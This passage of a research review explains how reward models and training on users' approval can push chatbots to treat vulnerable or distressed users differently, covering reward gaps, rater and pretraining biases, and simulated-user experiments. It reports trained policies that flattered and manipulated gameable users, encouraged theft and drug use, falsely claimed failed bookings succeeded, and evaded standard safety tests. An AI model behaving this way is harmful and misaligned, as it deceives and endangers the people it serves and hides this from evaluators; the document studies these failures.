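| Gap of +1 (distressed users) | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Gap of −1 (other users) | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| No gap, offset of −5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gap of +1 and offset of −5 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

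The last row matters most for interpreting the study by Harry and colleagues. A reward model could score every answer to a distressed user five points lower and still train a policy to validate that user far more than anyone else. Someone who saw only the low scores would wrongly conclude that the policy was learning to neglect distressed users. The extra validation may or may not help them.

The size of the change also depends on how often the base policy already gives that kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues show that the change scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that frequency, so it is largest when $p$ is one half and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If validating answers started at 1% instead of 30%, a reward gap of +1 at β = 1 would raise them only to 2.7%. The same reward-model flaw can therefore be nearly invisible after training one base policy and obvious after training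 another.

Under weak optimisation pressure the formula simplifies further. The change is then roughly

$$p^* - p \approx \beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is now the mean reward gap, the average score of answers with the trait minus the average score of those without it. At β = 0.1, a gap of +1 takes validating answers from 0.30 to 0.32. In this range, the sign of the average gap is enough to tell which way the policy will move.

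Under strong optimisation pressure, the mean reward gap may not show which behaviour training will favour, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives very large weight to rare high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction flips. In a numerical version, validating answers always score 1, while the other answers score 0 except for one in twenty, which scores 5. The others average only 0.25, so the mean gap favours validation. At β = 0.5 the trained policy validates a little more often, 31% of the time. At β = 1 the rare high-scoring answers outweigh the mean gap, and validation falls to 12%. A developer who measured the gap from a handful of answers could easily miss these rare answers.

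Best-of-N follows a related rule in which only the order of the scores matters. The change in the trait is $N$ times its covariance with $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers are validating. If every validating answer outscores every other answer, even by a thousandth of a point, best-of-4 returns a validating answer whenever at least one of the four drafts is validating, which happens $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, of the time. If every validating answer scores lower than every other answer, best-of-4 returns one only when all four drafts are validating, which happens less than 1% of the time. So a tiny gap between the groups can have a large effect if the scores within each group vary even less.

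### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap back to the people who supplied the comparisons. Only mixed pairs count, meaning comparisons between an answer with the trait and one without it. For each such pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the trait, and average over pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}\right]$$

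Here $y_1$ has the trait and $y_0$ lacks it. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule and the reward model learns from unlimited data, the mean reward gap equals $B(x)$.

In the 0.30 example, a gap of +1 corresponds to raters who choose the validating answer 73% of the time when the user sounds distressed, and a gap of −1 to raters who choose it 27% of the time when the user doesn't. Neither preference is extreme, and raters might think of both as ordinary tact. But at β = 1, even if the base policy validates both kinds of user equally often, these preferences are enough to make the trained model's validation rates differ by 40 percentage points.

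However, validating answers can win a majority of votes without the gap being positive, because raters' strong agreement against the worst answers can outweigh their usual preference. Suppose raters choose validating answers 60% of the time, except for the tenth that endorse something dangerous, which they choose only 1% of the time. Validating answers still win 54% of mixed comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so weak optimisation would make validation slightly rarer.

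Real raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can't be reproduced by giving each response a single score. Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias still produces a gap in the same direction, but they also give an example in which a positive $B$ of 0.32 goes with a slightly negative gap. The theorems also assume exact optimisation, so they describe the direction training pushes the model, but an actual training run may stop short or exploit an unrelated flaw in the reward model.

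### Tests on users with mistaken beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are with quiz questions to which a user adds a doubtful belief. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't really sure. In another setup, the user challenges a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under one to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

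On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Because the corrections scored higher on most prompts, a figure averaged over all prompts would hide this minority.

The measured gaps may partly reflect style, because an instruction to support the user could produce warmer, more confident prose, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Not every prompt contained a real error. In one published example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing would not mislead anyone.

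They next checked whether the gaps predict behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, drew ordinary answers from a different language model, and applied best-of-N with the same reward model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often where the gap favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. Some of this is true by construction, since a reward model that prefers agreement will select it. The result is still informative because a gap measured on answers that one model was instructed to write carried over to the ordinary answers of another.

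The researchers also compared that second model with an existing PPO-trained version of it, which was more sycophantic. This comparison is weaker evidence because it pools all prompts and doesn't isolate the gaps measured in the first experiment. None of these prompts signalled distress or poor English. The theorems also apply to such cues, but further experiments would have to measure how often those cues produce a gap and in which direction.

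### The same answer under swapped prompts

Demir and colleagues came closer to separating an offset from a ranking effect for cues about who the user is. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in a stated race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and kept 1,737 pairs where they judged that the difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored each answer under both prompts in its pair. They compared scores only for answers without words that the swap would have changed, such as "she" or "his", so the answer was the same under both prompts.

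The scores were higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons, by 0.243 on average, and under the male prompt in 73.8%, by 0.236. Harry and colleagues' design would have stopped at a result of this kind. But Demir and colleagues also had answers written for both sides of each pair, and the advantage depended on which side an answer came from:

| | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt |
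|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the white prompt | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Advantage of the male prompt | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The average of the two entries in each row, about 0.24 for race and 0.23 for gender, is how much higher answers score under the white or male prompt, whichever prompt they were written for. This acts as a score offset, which has no effect in GRPO. Half the difference between the entries, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is what Demir and colleagues call the own-prompt bonus. An answer gains this much under the prompt it was written for and loses the same amount under the other.

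The bonus is a ranking effect. When the reward model scores an answer written for the male prompt and one written for the female prompt under both prompts, the "male" answer's lead over the "female" one is on average 0.29 points larger under the male prompt. GRPO compares answers under one prompt, so it rewards the policy for giving men the first kind of answer and women the second. At β = 1, where β multiplies the reward, a difference of 0.29 would multiply the relative odds of the two answers by only about 1.3. But Demir and colleagues trained with a KL penalty of 0.001, equivalent to a β of 1,000. Although their policy won't have reached the optimum for that setting in 1,000 training steps, the penalty did little to limit how much it changed.

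The answers left out of the comparison could also have made a difference. An answer that mentions the user's gender is more likely to be tailored to it, so the bonus might be larger across all answers than among the neutral ones that could be scored unchanged. But some of this tailoring may be harmless variation that the reward model happens to score higher.

Training had the effect one would expect from the bonus. Demir and colleagues started from a model trained only on conversations that didn't mention people, and its answers to the two prompts in a pair scored almost the same. After plain GRPO, answers written for one group scored higher under that group's prompt than answers written for the other group, even after the researchers swapped the gendered or racial words. The policy had learned to answer the groups differently in ways that earned higher reward. Three language-model judges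 also marked the trained policy down for differences in substance and tone, assumptions about the user's abilities, and unprompted remarks about race or gender. Its general helpfulness score rose during training.

Individual judgements were noisy, with only fair agreement between judges after allowing for chance. Demir and colleagues did not train a policy on a reward model without the bonus, so they can't say exactly how much of the drift the bonus caused. However, modifying the reward to compare the two groups' answers under the same prompt reduced the drift. The results come from one reward model and a 4-billion-parameter policy.

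They also concern cues of a word or two that the researchers had judged irrelevant to the task. Distress usually runs through a whole message and often affects what a good answer would be, so some own-prompt bonus for distressed users would be desirable. The single-answer scores that Harry and colleagues published can't show the size or direction of any such bonus.

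## Where a reward model's unchosen preferences come from

Demir and colleagues found that one of Skywork's reward models favours different answers under male and female prompts, which its developers presumably never intended. Such preferences can enter a reward model in three ways. Raters' own tastes affect which answers they choose. The language model that developers convert into a reward model already has leanings from pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. And a reward model can fit the raters' choices by rewarding features that tend to appear in better answers but don't make them better.

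### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers. Of the nineteen who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and only two had no university degree. Among the raters Anthropic selected for its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, 68% were white, compared with 82% of the wider pool. Anthropic largely let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and its researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

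These figures describe the raters behind the models of 2022. Open datasets now give more detail about raters. In PRISM, about 1,400 people chatted with 21 language models and rated the answers. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, count 77 pieces of information about each rater. Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has 28 per person.

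Raters' education seems to affect which answers they prefer. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a small network called a sparse autoencoder to break the differences between paired answers into 32 features per dataset. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length equal. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters with different levels of education differed in how strongly they preferred lists to prose, and practical suggestions to cultural or spiritual reflections. If most raters are graduates, they will therefore pull the reward model towards graduates' preferences, whoever uses the policy.

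Recruiting more people with little schooling may not be enough to fix this. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data to compare its predictions for choices it had and had not trained on. On Community Alignment, it did much worse on unseen choices by raters with at most a secondary education. These raters did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to bring in less educated people, so something else about that wave may explain the gap.

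### Why a rater might choose the supportive answer

A rater who compares two replies to a panicking student can quickly see which is kinder. Judging the advice takes longer, and the rater never finds out whether the student passed. If both replies seem sound, the rater may choose the kinder one. Contradicting someone in distress may also feel unkind, even when they are wrong.

These are plausible reasons, but raters don't always prefer support. Movva and colleagues found these changes in an answer's chance of winning:

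| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 |
| PRISM | Generic emotional support instead of actionable advice | +7 |
| Community Alignment | A focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps instead of abstract advice about mindset | +17 |

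The figures suggest that a reward model trained on Reddit votes and one trained on Community Alignment could score sympathetic answers in opposite ways, even though each accurately reflects its raters' preferences. However, the features are not identical, and the figures cover all kinds of prompts, not just those from people in distress.

Part of the difference may come from what raters think their job is. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the reasons raters gave for their choices in HelpSteer 2, another preference dataset. Words about tone appeared in 3.6% of the records and words about factual accuracy in 25.1%. In PRISM's opening survey, where people described what they wanted from AI in general, tone came up in 25.5%. People who care about tone in principle may pay little attention to it when they compare two answers, or warmth may influence them but go unmentioned in their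 reasons. A keyword count can't tell these explanations apart.

Raters' working conditions could also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree won't reveal it. For example, if a whole team is rushing to finish a batch, they may all pick the reply that is quicker to read. A long, careful answer to somebody in crisis would then lose, and the raters' agreement would make that result look reliable.

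Raters can also choose only from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that recorded preferences shifted towards self-expression when the options included the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta language model, because that model's answers overwhelmingly leaned that way. By the same logic, if every candidate answer to a distressed user opens with sympathy, the comparisons contain no information about whether sympathy is a good idea. The reward model will still score an unsympathetic answer if it is given one later, but that score won't reflect any rater's judgement of sympathy.

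### Rating answers to one's own prompts

The InstructGPT contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. The person who writes the prompt also picks the better answer in PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF (the dataset Anthropic released with its 2022 paper) and Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors compare two anonymous models). One conjecture is that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce rewards that favour agreement, because an answer that contradicts the prompt also contradicts them. If the woman with the credit card debt had already half decided to invest, she might prefer the answer that let her do so, while a stranger might see the flaw in her plan.

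The opposite is also plausible, because she knows things about her life that she didn't write down and so may notice that an answer doesn't fit her situation when a stranger wouldn't.

The evidence for the conjecture is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often people preferred validating answers in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. This preference was common when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, the winning answers were only slightly more likely than the losing ones to agree inappropriately, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference. People rated answers to their own prompts in all three datasets, so we would expect a larger effect if the conjecture were true. Verhoeven and colleagues found something similar in reward models. The models were worse at predicting a user's choice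 when the user had picked an answer that adopted their framing without question over one that did not, unless the models had trained on that choice. The general rule they had learned evidently didn't favour such answers strongly.

Comparing datasets gives mixed results too. Answers that take a critical stance tend to win on Reddit, where readers other than the author vote, and to lose in Community Alignment, which fits the conjecture. But prompt authors also differ from one another. Refusing a request cuts an answer's chance of winning in Chatbot Arena by 31 points, whereas HH-RLHF's raters preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. The setting and the instructions appear to matter at least as much as who wrote the prompt. A proper test would have the author and a stranger rate the same pair of answers.

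### What the reward model inherits from pretraining

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and train the result on preference data. This starting model is the reward model's base model. It can be a different model from the base policy that the reward model later helps to train.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how much of the base model survives this conversion. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The researchers gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in the vocabulary as the answer. This ranks every one-token answer, including rare ones with extreme scores that sampling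 from a policy could miss.

In an earlier search of this kind, a reward model built on Gemma, Google's open model family, gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To find out how general this was, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers grouped the answers using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", while communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than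 the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't simply favouring the same words regardless of the question. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The Llama-based reward models did not always rank freedom above love. Their ten top-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models. The Gemma-based models also ranked words about care higher in a second word list, which covers moral concerns. That result may be the closest the study comes to measuring an attitude towards vulnerable people.

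#### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the base models were responsible, the difference should already exist before any reward training. The researchers checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as ordinary language models, gave to the same words. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

They also compared the two language models without a word list. Rearranging the exact solution for the optimal policy shows that any language model $\pi_2$ could be the result of training another one, $\pi_1$, against the reward

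$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

So the researchers could ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama, and which tokens that reward would favour most and least. The raw ratio is a bad guide because it gives huge scores to junk. A token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, though neither model would ever write it. A word that goes from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of only 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

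$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_1+\pi_2)\,(\log \pi_2 - \log \pi_1)$$

The junk token now scores about 0.000003 and the real word about 0.35. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure recovered all ten.

Applied to Gemma and Llama, it ranked "Freedom" first among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models seem unlikely to remove the difference.

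#### How much preference data it takes to remove

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. With Skywork's set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest early on, as expected if it came from the base models. It narrowed, then stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed.

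In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank as the number of comparisons grew, but it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two close together. The choice of dataset made little difference. However, a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after training on the largest dataset. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The method used to train those two was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the base model's values as well.

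This is strong evidence that a reward model's base model affects its preferences, because the researchers changed the base model and kept the preference data the same. The implications for vulnerable users are less certain, because Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers to questions that contained no cues about the user. Nobody has shown that preferences for single words carry over to advice. If they do, a reward model that leans towards communion might favour telling the panicking student to talk to a friend, and one that leans towards agency might favour telling him to make a plan.

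Even if it does, the lean might be the same for every user. It could still affect some users more than others, because training changes a trait most when the base policy's answers vary in it. Answers to a distressed user probably vary a lot in how much they discuss relationships, while answers about a spreadsheet formula hardly vary at all. The base model may also have learned more specific patterns in pretraining, such as how people on internet forums reply to someone who apologises a lot or makes spelling mistakes. Such patterns would directly cause reactions to user cues, though the experiments did not test for them.

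### Features that accompany good answers

A reward model can predict every choice in its training data and still be wrong about why raters made them. Suppose that in a set of comparisons the winning answer always gives good advice in a warm tone, and the losing answer always gives bad advice in a cold one. Let the score be

$$r = a\,q + b\,w$$

where $q$ is 1 for good advice and 0 for bad, and $w$ is 1 for a warm tone and 0 for a cold one. The difference between the two scores is $a+b$ in every pair, so the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on that sum. A reward model with $a=2$ and $b=0$ and one with $a=0$ and $b=2$ both give the winning answer an 88% chance, and no test on similar data can tell them apart. But if a cold answer with good advice then meets a warm answer with bad advice, the first reward model gives the warm answer a 12% chance and the second gives it 88%.

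The same ambiguity can affect how a reward model ranks responses to vulnerable users. If warmth and good advice go together only in comparisons where the user sounds distressed, the data leave the value of warmth unclear only for those users. The model might then reward warmth for them and ignore it for everyone else. Nobody would have chosen that, and the raters may have cared only about the advice.

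*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure what reward models pick up in this way. The researchers compared two public OpenAssistant reward models, one trained on the other's data plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in all 160,800 HH-RLHF comparisons for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were by-products. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to the score, holding the prompt and the other features constant, so each estimate is a kind of reward gap.

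Training on HH-RLHF largely did what Anthropic intended. The effect of harmlessness on the score rose from −0.85 to +2.09. The effect of eloquence, which was not one of the target values, fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but remained positive. An eloquent answer may be worse for a reader with limited English.

Even after this training, in 26% of the comparisons the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. Some of these disagreements may be due to rater error, or to pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with the human in such cases, and it rated the two answers equal in helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of all pairs.

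In a further test, Revel and colleagues had a language model reword a 1% sample of the answers without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices dropped from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the rewording made the chosen answer less positive or the rejected answer more positive, the odds of the reward model switching to the rejected answer rose by 12% to 13%. The effect is small, but an upbeat tone could easily be out of place in a reply to someone who is grieving.

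Movva and colleagues found a clearer example of a preference that a reward model could overgeneralise. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that raters marked it down because it was irrelevant to the request, such as help with an outfit for a formal event or a first website. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including where the user asks about it. The dislike of answers about emotions and well-being in the same dataset could have a similar origin. If most of those prompts came from people who wanted travel tips or practical help, a reward model might learn to treat talk of feelings as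 padding, even when the user is in distress.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that raters may reward validation because users are often right, and still teach a reward model to score agreement itself highly.

Such carry-over is more likely if preference data contain little information about how the best answer depends on the user. Movva and colleagues tried to predict raters' choices from numerical summaries of the two answers, with and without the prompt. Adding the prompt raised average accuracy from 0.717 to at most 0.726, where 0.5 is guessing. On HH-RLHF the gain was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674. These figures understate how much the prompt matters, because the answers often repeat details from it. Even so, a reward model could do well on such data while making little use of information about the user, so its behaviour towards unusual users would be largely untested.

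Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models fall back on simple rules in unfamiliar cases. On unseen comparisons, the models relied heavily on length and on whether the answer complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as cases where the user preferred a very short answer or a refusal. Some vulnerable users depend on such exceptions. The girl recovering from anorexia needs an answer that doesn't comply fully, and a reader with little English may need a short one. The reward models in the main experiment had only about a billion parameters, but a scaled-down experiment with a larger base model led to the same conclusions.

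A neutral reward model would not remove this problem entirely. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed with best-of-N that optimisation can amplify a bias that accompanies quality, even when the scorer does not have that bias.

### Why two reward models might react in opposite ways

Of the three sources, pretraining has the best experimental support as a cause of opposite preferences, since changing only the base model was enough to produce them. But it does not explain well why Skywork and ArmoRM disagreed in the results Harry and colleagues reported. Christian and colleagues list 8-billion-parameter reward models under both names, with Skywork built on Llama 3.1 and ArmoRM on Llama 3. If Harry and colleagues used these versions, the two reward models share a base family and still moved in opposite directions. DeBERTa-RM, which judging by its name has a much older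 and smaller base, moved the same way as Skywork.

Raters' attitudes to distressed people are not an obvious explanation either. Harry and colleagues measured changes in the score of a single answer. These changes may only be score offsets, which raters' comparisons do not determine, so they depend on the base model and on side effects of training. For instance, a network that has learned to give lower scores to rambling answers might also give lower scores when the prompt is rambling.

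That leaves the training data and the design of the two reward models as the most likely explanation. Unlike a standard reward model, ArmoRM scores an answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Placing a profile card before the question could therefore change the weights, and so change the score of the same answer. This is a guess based on the design, since Harry and colleagues did not examine why the scores changed.

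Opposite ranking effects would need a different explanation, because in that case raters' choices do constrain the reward model. The figures for emotional support in the Reddit, PRISM and Community Alignment data show that different groups of raters can have different preferences, which could produce opposite effects. Features that accompany good answers could also produce them even if raters agreed, as in the example of warmth and good advice.

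None of these experiments varied the raters, the base model and the preference data separately while measuring reactions to distress, dialect or poverty. Christian and colleagues' set-up could be adapted to do this, using reward models with different bases but identical preference data to score several answers to the same question, with and without a sign of distress. If the sign of distress changed the rankings differently from one model to another, the base would be responsible. Repeating the test with one base and several preference datasets would show how much the data contribute. Having different people rate the same pairs of answers would separate the raters' tastes from the features of the answers.

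## Training on users' approval and the targeting of persuadable users

A chatbot's users have to live with its answers, which paid raters seldom do. Many products let users react to an answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give three reasons why companies want to train on these reactions: they are free, they favour models that people keep using, and they may help a model adapt to each person.

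When a policy is trained on users' approval, the prompt contains information about the person who will rate the answer. The policy can therefore get a higher reward by giving harmful answers to the users who approve of them and good answers to everyone else. A policy normally has no information about a paid rater, so training with paid raters can only exploit weaknesses that many of them share.

### Why a small group is enough

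Suppose users who have lost money gambling ask a chatbot whether to place one more bet, and rate the reply from 1 to 10. Gameable users give 8 to a reply that encourages them and 4 to one that discourages them. Other users give 2 and 7. If 2% of users are gameable and the policy can't tell them apart, encouragement changes the average rating by

$$0.02 \times 4 + 0.98 \times (-5) = -4.82$$

so training all but eliminates it. Now suppose the prompt contains a cue that identifies the gameable users. For them, encouragement has a reward gap of +4. If the base policy encourages 1% of the time, the formula for a trait that an answer either has or lacks gives 36% after training at β = 1 and 97% at β = 2. For everyone else, encouragement drops below one reply in 10,000.

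In theory, the share of gameable users doesn't affect this result, because the best policy for one prompt doesn't depend on how common that prompt is. In practice, the share matters a little, since training needs enough examples to connect the cue with the ratings. The result is an ordinary ranking effect, and the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues applies to it, but here the effect comes from the user's own taste.

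A weaker cue can also lead the policy to encourage users. With these ratings, encouragement has a higher expected rating than an honest reply whenever the chance that a user with the cue is gameable exceeds five in nine, or about 56%. Just above that threshold, the policy would also encourage the other 44% or so of users with the cue, who would have preferred an honest reply.

### An experiment with simulated users

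Williams and colleagues tested whether training would find such a strategy unprompted. They built four settings, with about 130,000 opening situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user tempted by drugs, gambling, theft or violence talks to a therapy chatbot | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking |
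| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions | The wording of a question reveals the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A second language model simulated all the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, so it acted as a reward model without being trained on preference data. The simulator was Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three settings and GPT-4o-mini in the action-advice setting, where Llama's behaviour wasn't realistic enough.

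The policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied to a batch of new situations. The researchers marked the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the policy on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad and so doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated policy replied to a new batch, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

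The starting policy had already had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere, with some exceptions in action-advice. When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit says she is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained policy calls the plan clever, describes the theft as a temporary loan and advises her on keeping the stock records in order.

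The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although Williams and colleagues tuned the training less for them.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Not everybody wants encouragement to gamble or steal, so the researchers also mixed gameable and other users in therapy-talk. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes for gameable users listed traits such as relying too much on the chatbot or believing whatever it says, while those for other users suggested that they were independent.

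Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect was fading at 2%, so it may persist when the share is even smaller.

One example compares how a policy trained with 10% gameable users responds to two versions of the same man. He is a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and is afraid of losing his job because he can barely stay awake. When his notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot, the policy tells him to take a small dose. When they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, the policy suggests exercise or meditation.

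A note that somebody is gullible is a very direct cue. In follow-up runs, with half the users gameable, the researchers replaced it with others:

- In one run, the notes differed only in favourite colour, with red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.
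- In another, there were no notes and the messages gave little away. The policy struggled to tell the users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- In a third, both kinds of user began identically and differed only in how they continued the conversation. The policy behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The colour experiment is the most worrying for vulnerable users in general, because the policy could target users without a concept of vulnerability, using only a cue in the prompt that correlated with approval. If people who make many spelling mistakes or mention debts approved of bad advice more often, a policy could learn to use those cues as it used red. It would then also give harmful advice to people who show the same cues but would never have approved of it. Williams and colleagues did not test such cues.

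### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Developers would normally try to prevent this with more safety training. Williams and colleagues mixed two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every training round. The policy still learned most of the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

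In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful. It seems to have extrapolated from borderline replies, which passed the filter and earned higher ratings than more cautious ones. A developer who inspected only the filtered training data might therefore see little wrong.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers used one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy. In the first sycophancy test, users suggest an answer to a quiz question, and in the second, they ask for comments on work they say they like or wrote. Scores often hardly changed after training, and for the policy trained with 2% gameable users they matched those of the starting model. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't make therapy-talk much safer.

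The likely reason is that the test prompts contained no cue that the user was gameable. Tests on prompts like those used in training would include that cue. Asking the policy about its principles would not have helped either. When the researchers asked a policy trained to recommend substance use whether doing so is ever excusable, it answered no.

### What simulated approval can establish

The experiment's design encouraged some simulated users to approve of harmful answers. The instructions specify what each user wants. In the overspending scenario, for example, a gameable user wants the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, while another user wants it to advise against overspending. The instructions also specify that the user hates replies that refuse to engage. The booking tool always fails, and in the action-advice setting, users who take the harmful step have a good experience,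 which raises their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic.

The researchers reply that they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. The result is relevant if a small minority of real users give feedback like this. People do have biases, judge advice before they see its effects and miss errors that they can't observe. An experiment on real users would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

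This is a good defence of the claim that the incentive exists, but it is less convincing about how easily training would find a small group in practice. The simulated users rated every conversation by a consistent rule, and the researchers kept only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. Real feedback is far rarer and noisier, so a real group of 2% would be harder to learn about, although a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has a lot of feedback to learn from.

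### A later test with eleven models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They again used simulated users, made half of them gameable, and trained the models with GRPO instead of KTO. The original prompts in action-advice and political-questions did not clearly show which users were gameable, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some messages to make the users sound more or less eager for validation, or more or less fixed in their politics.

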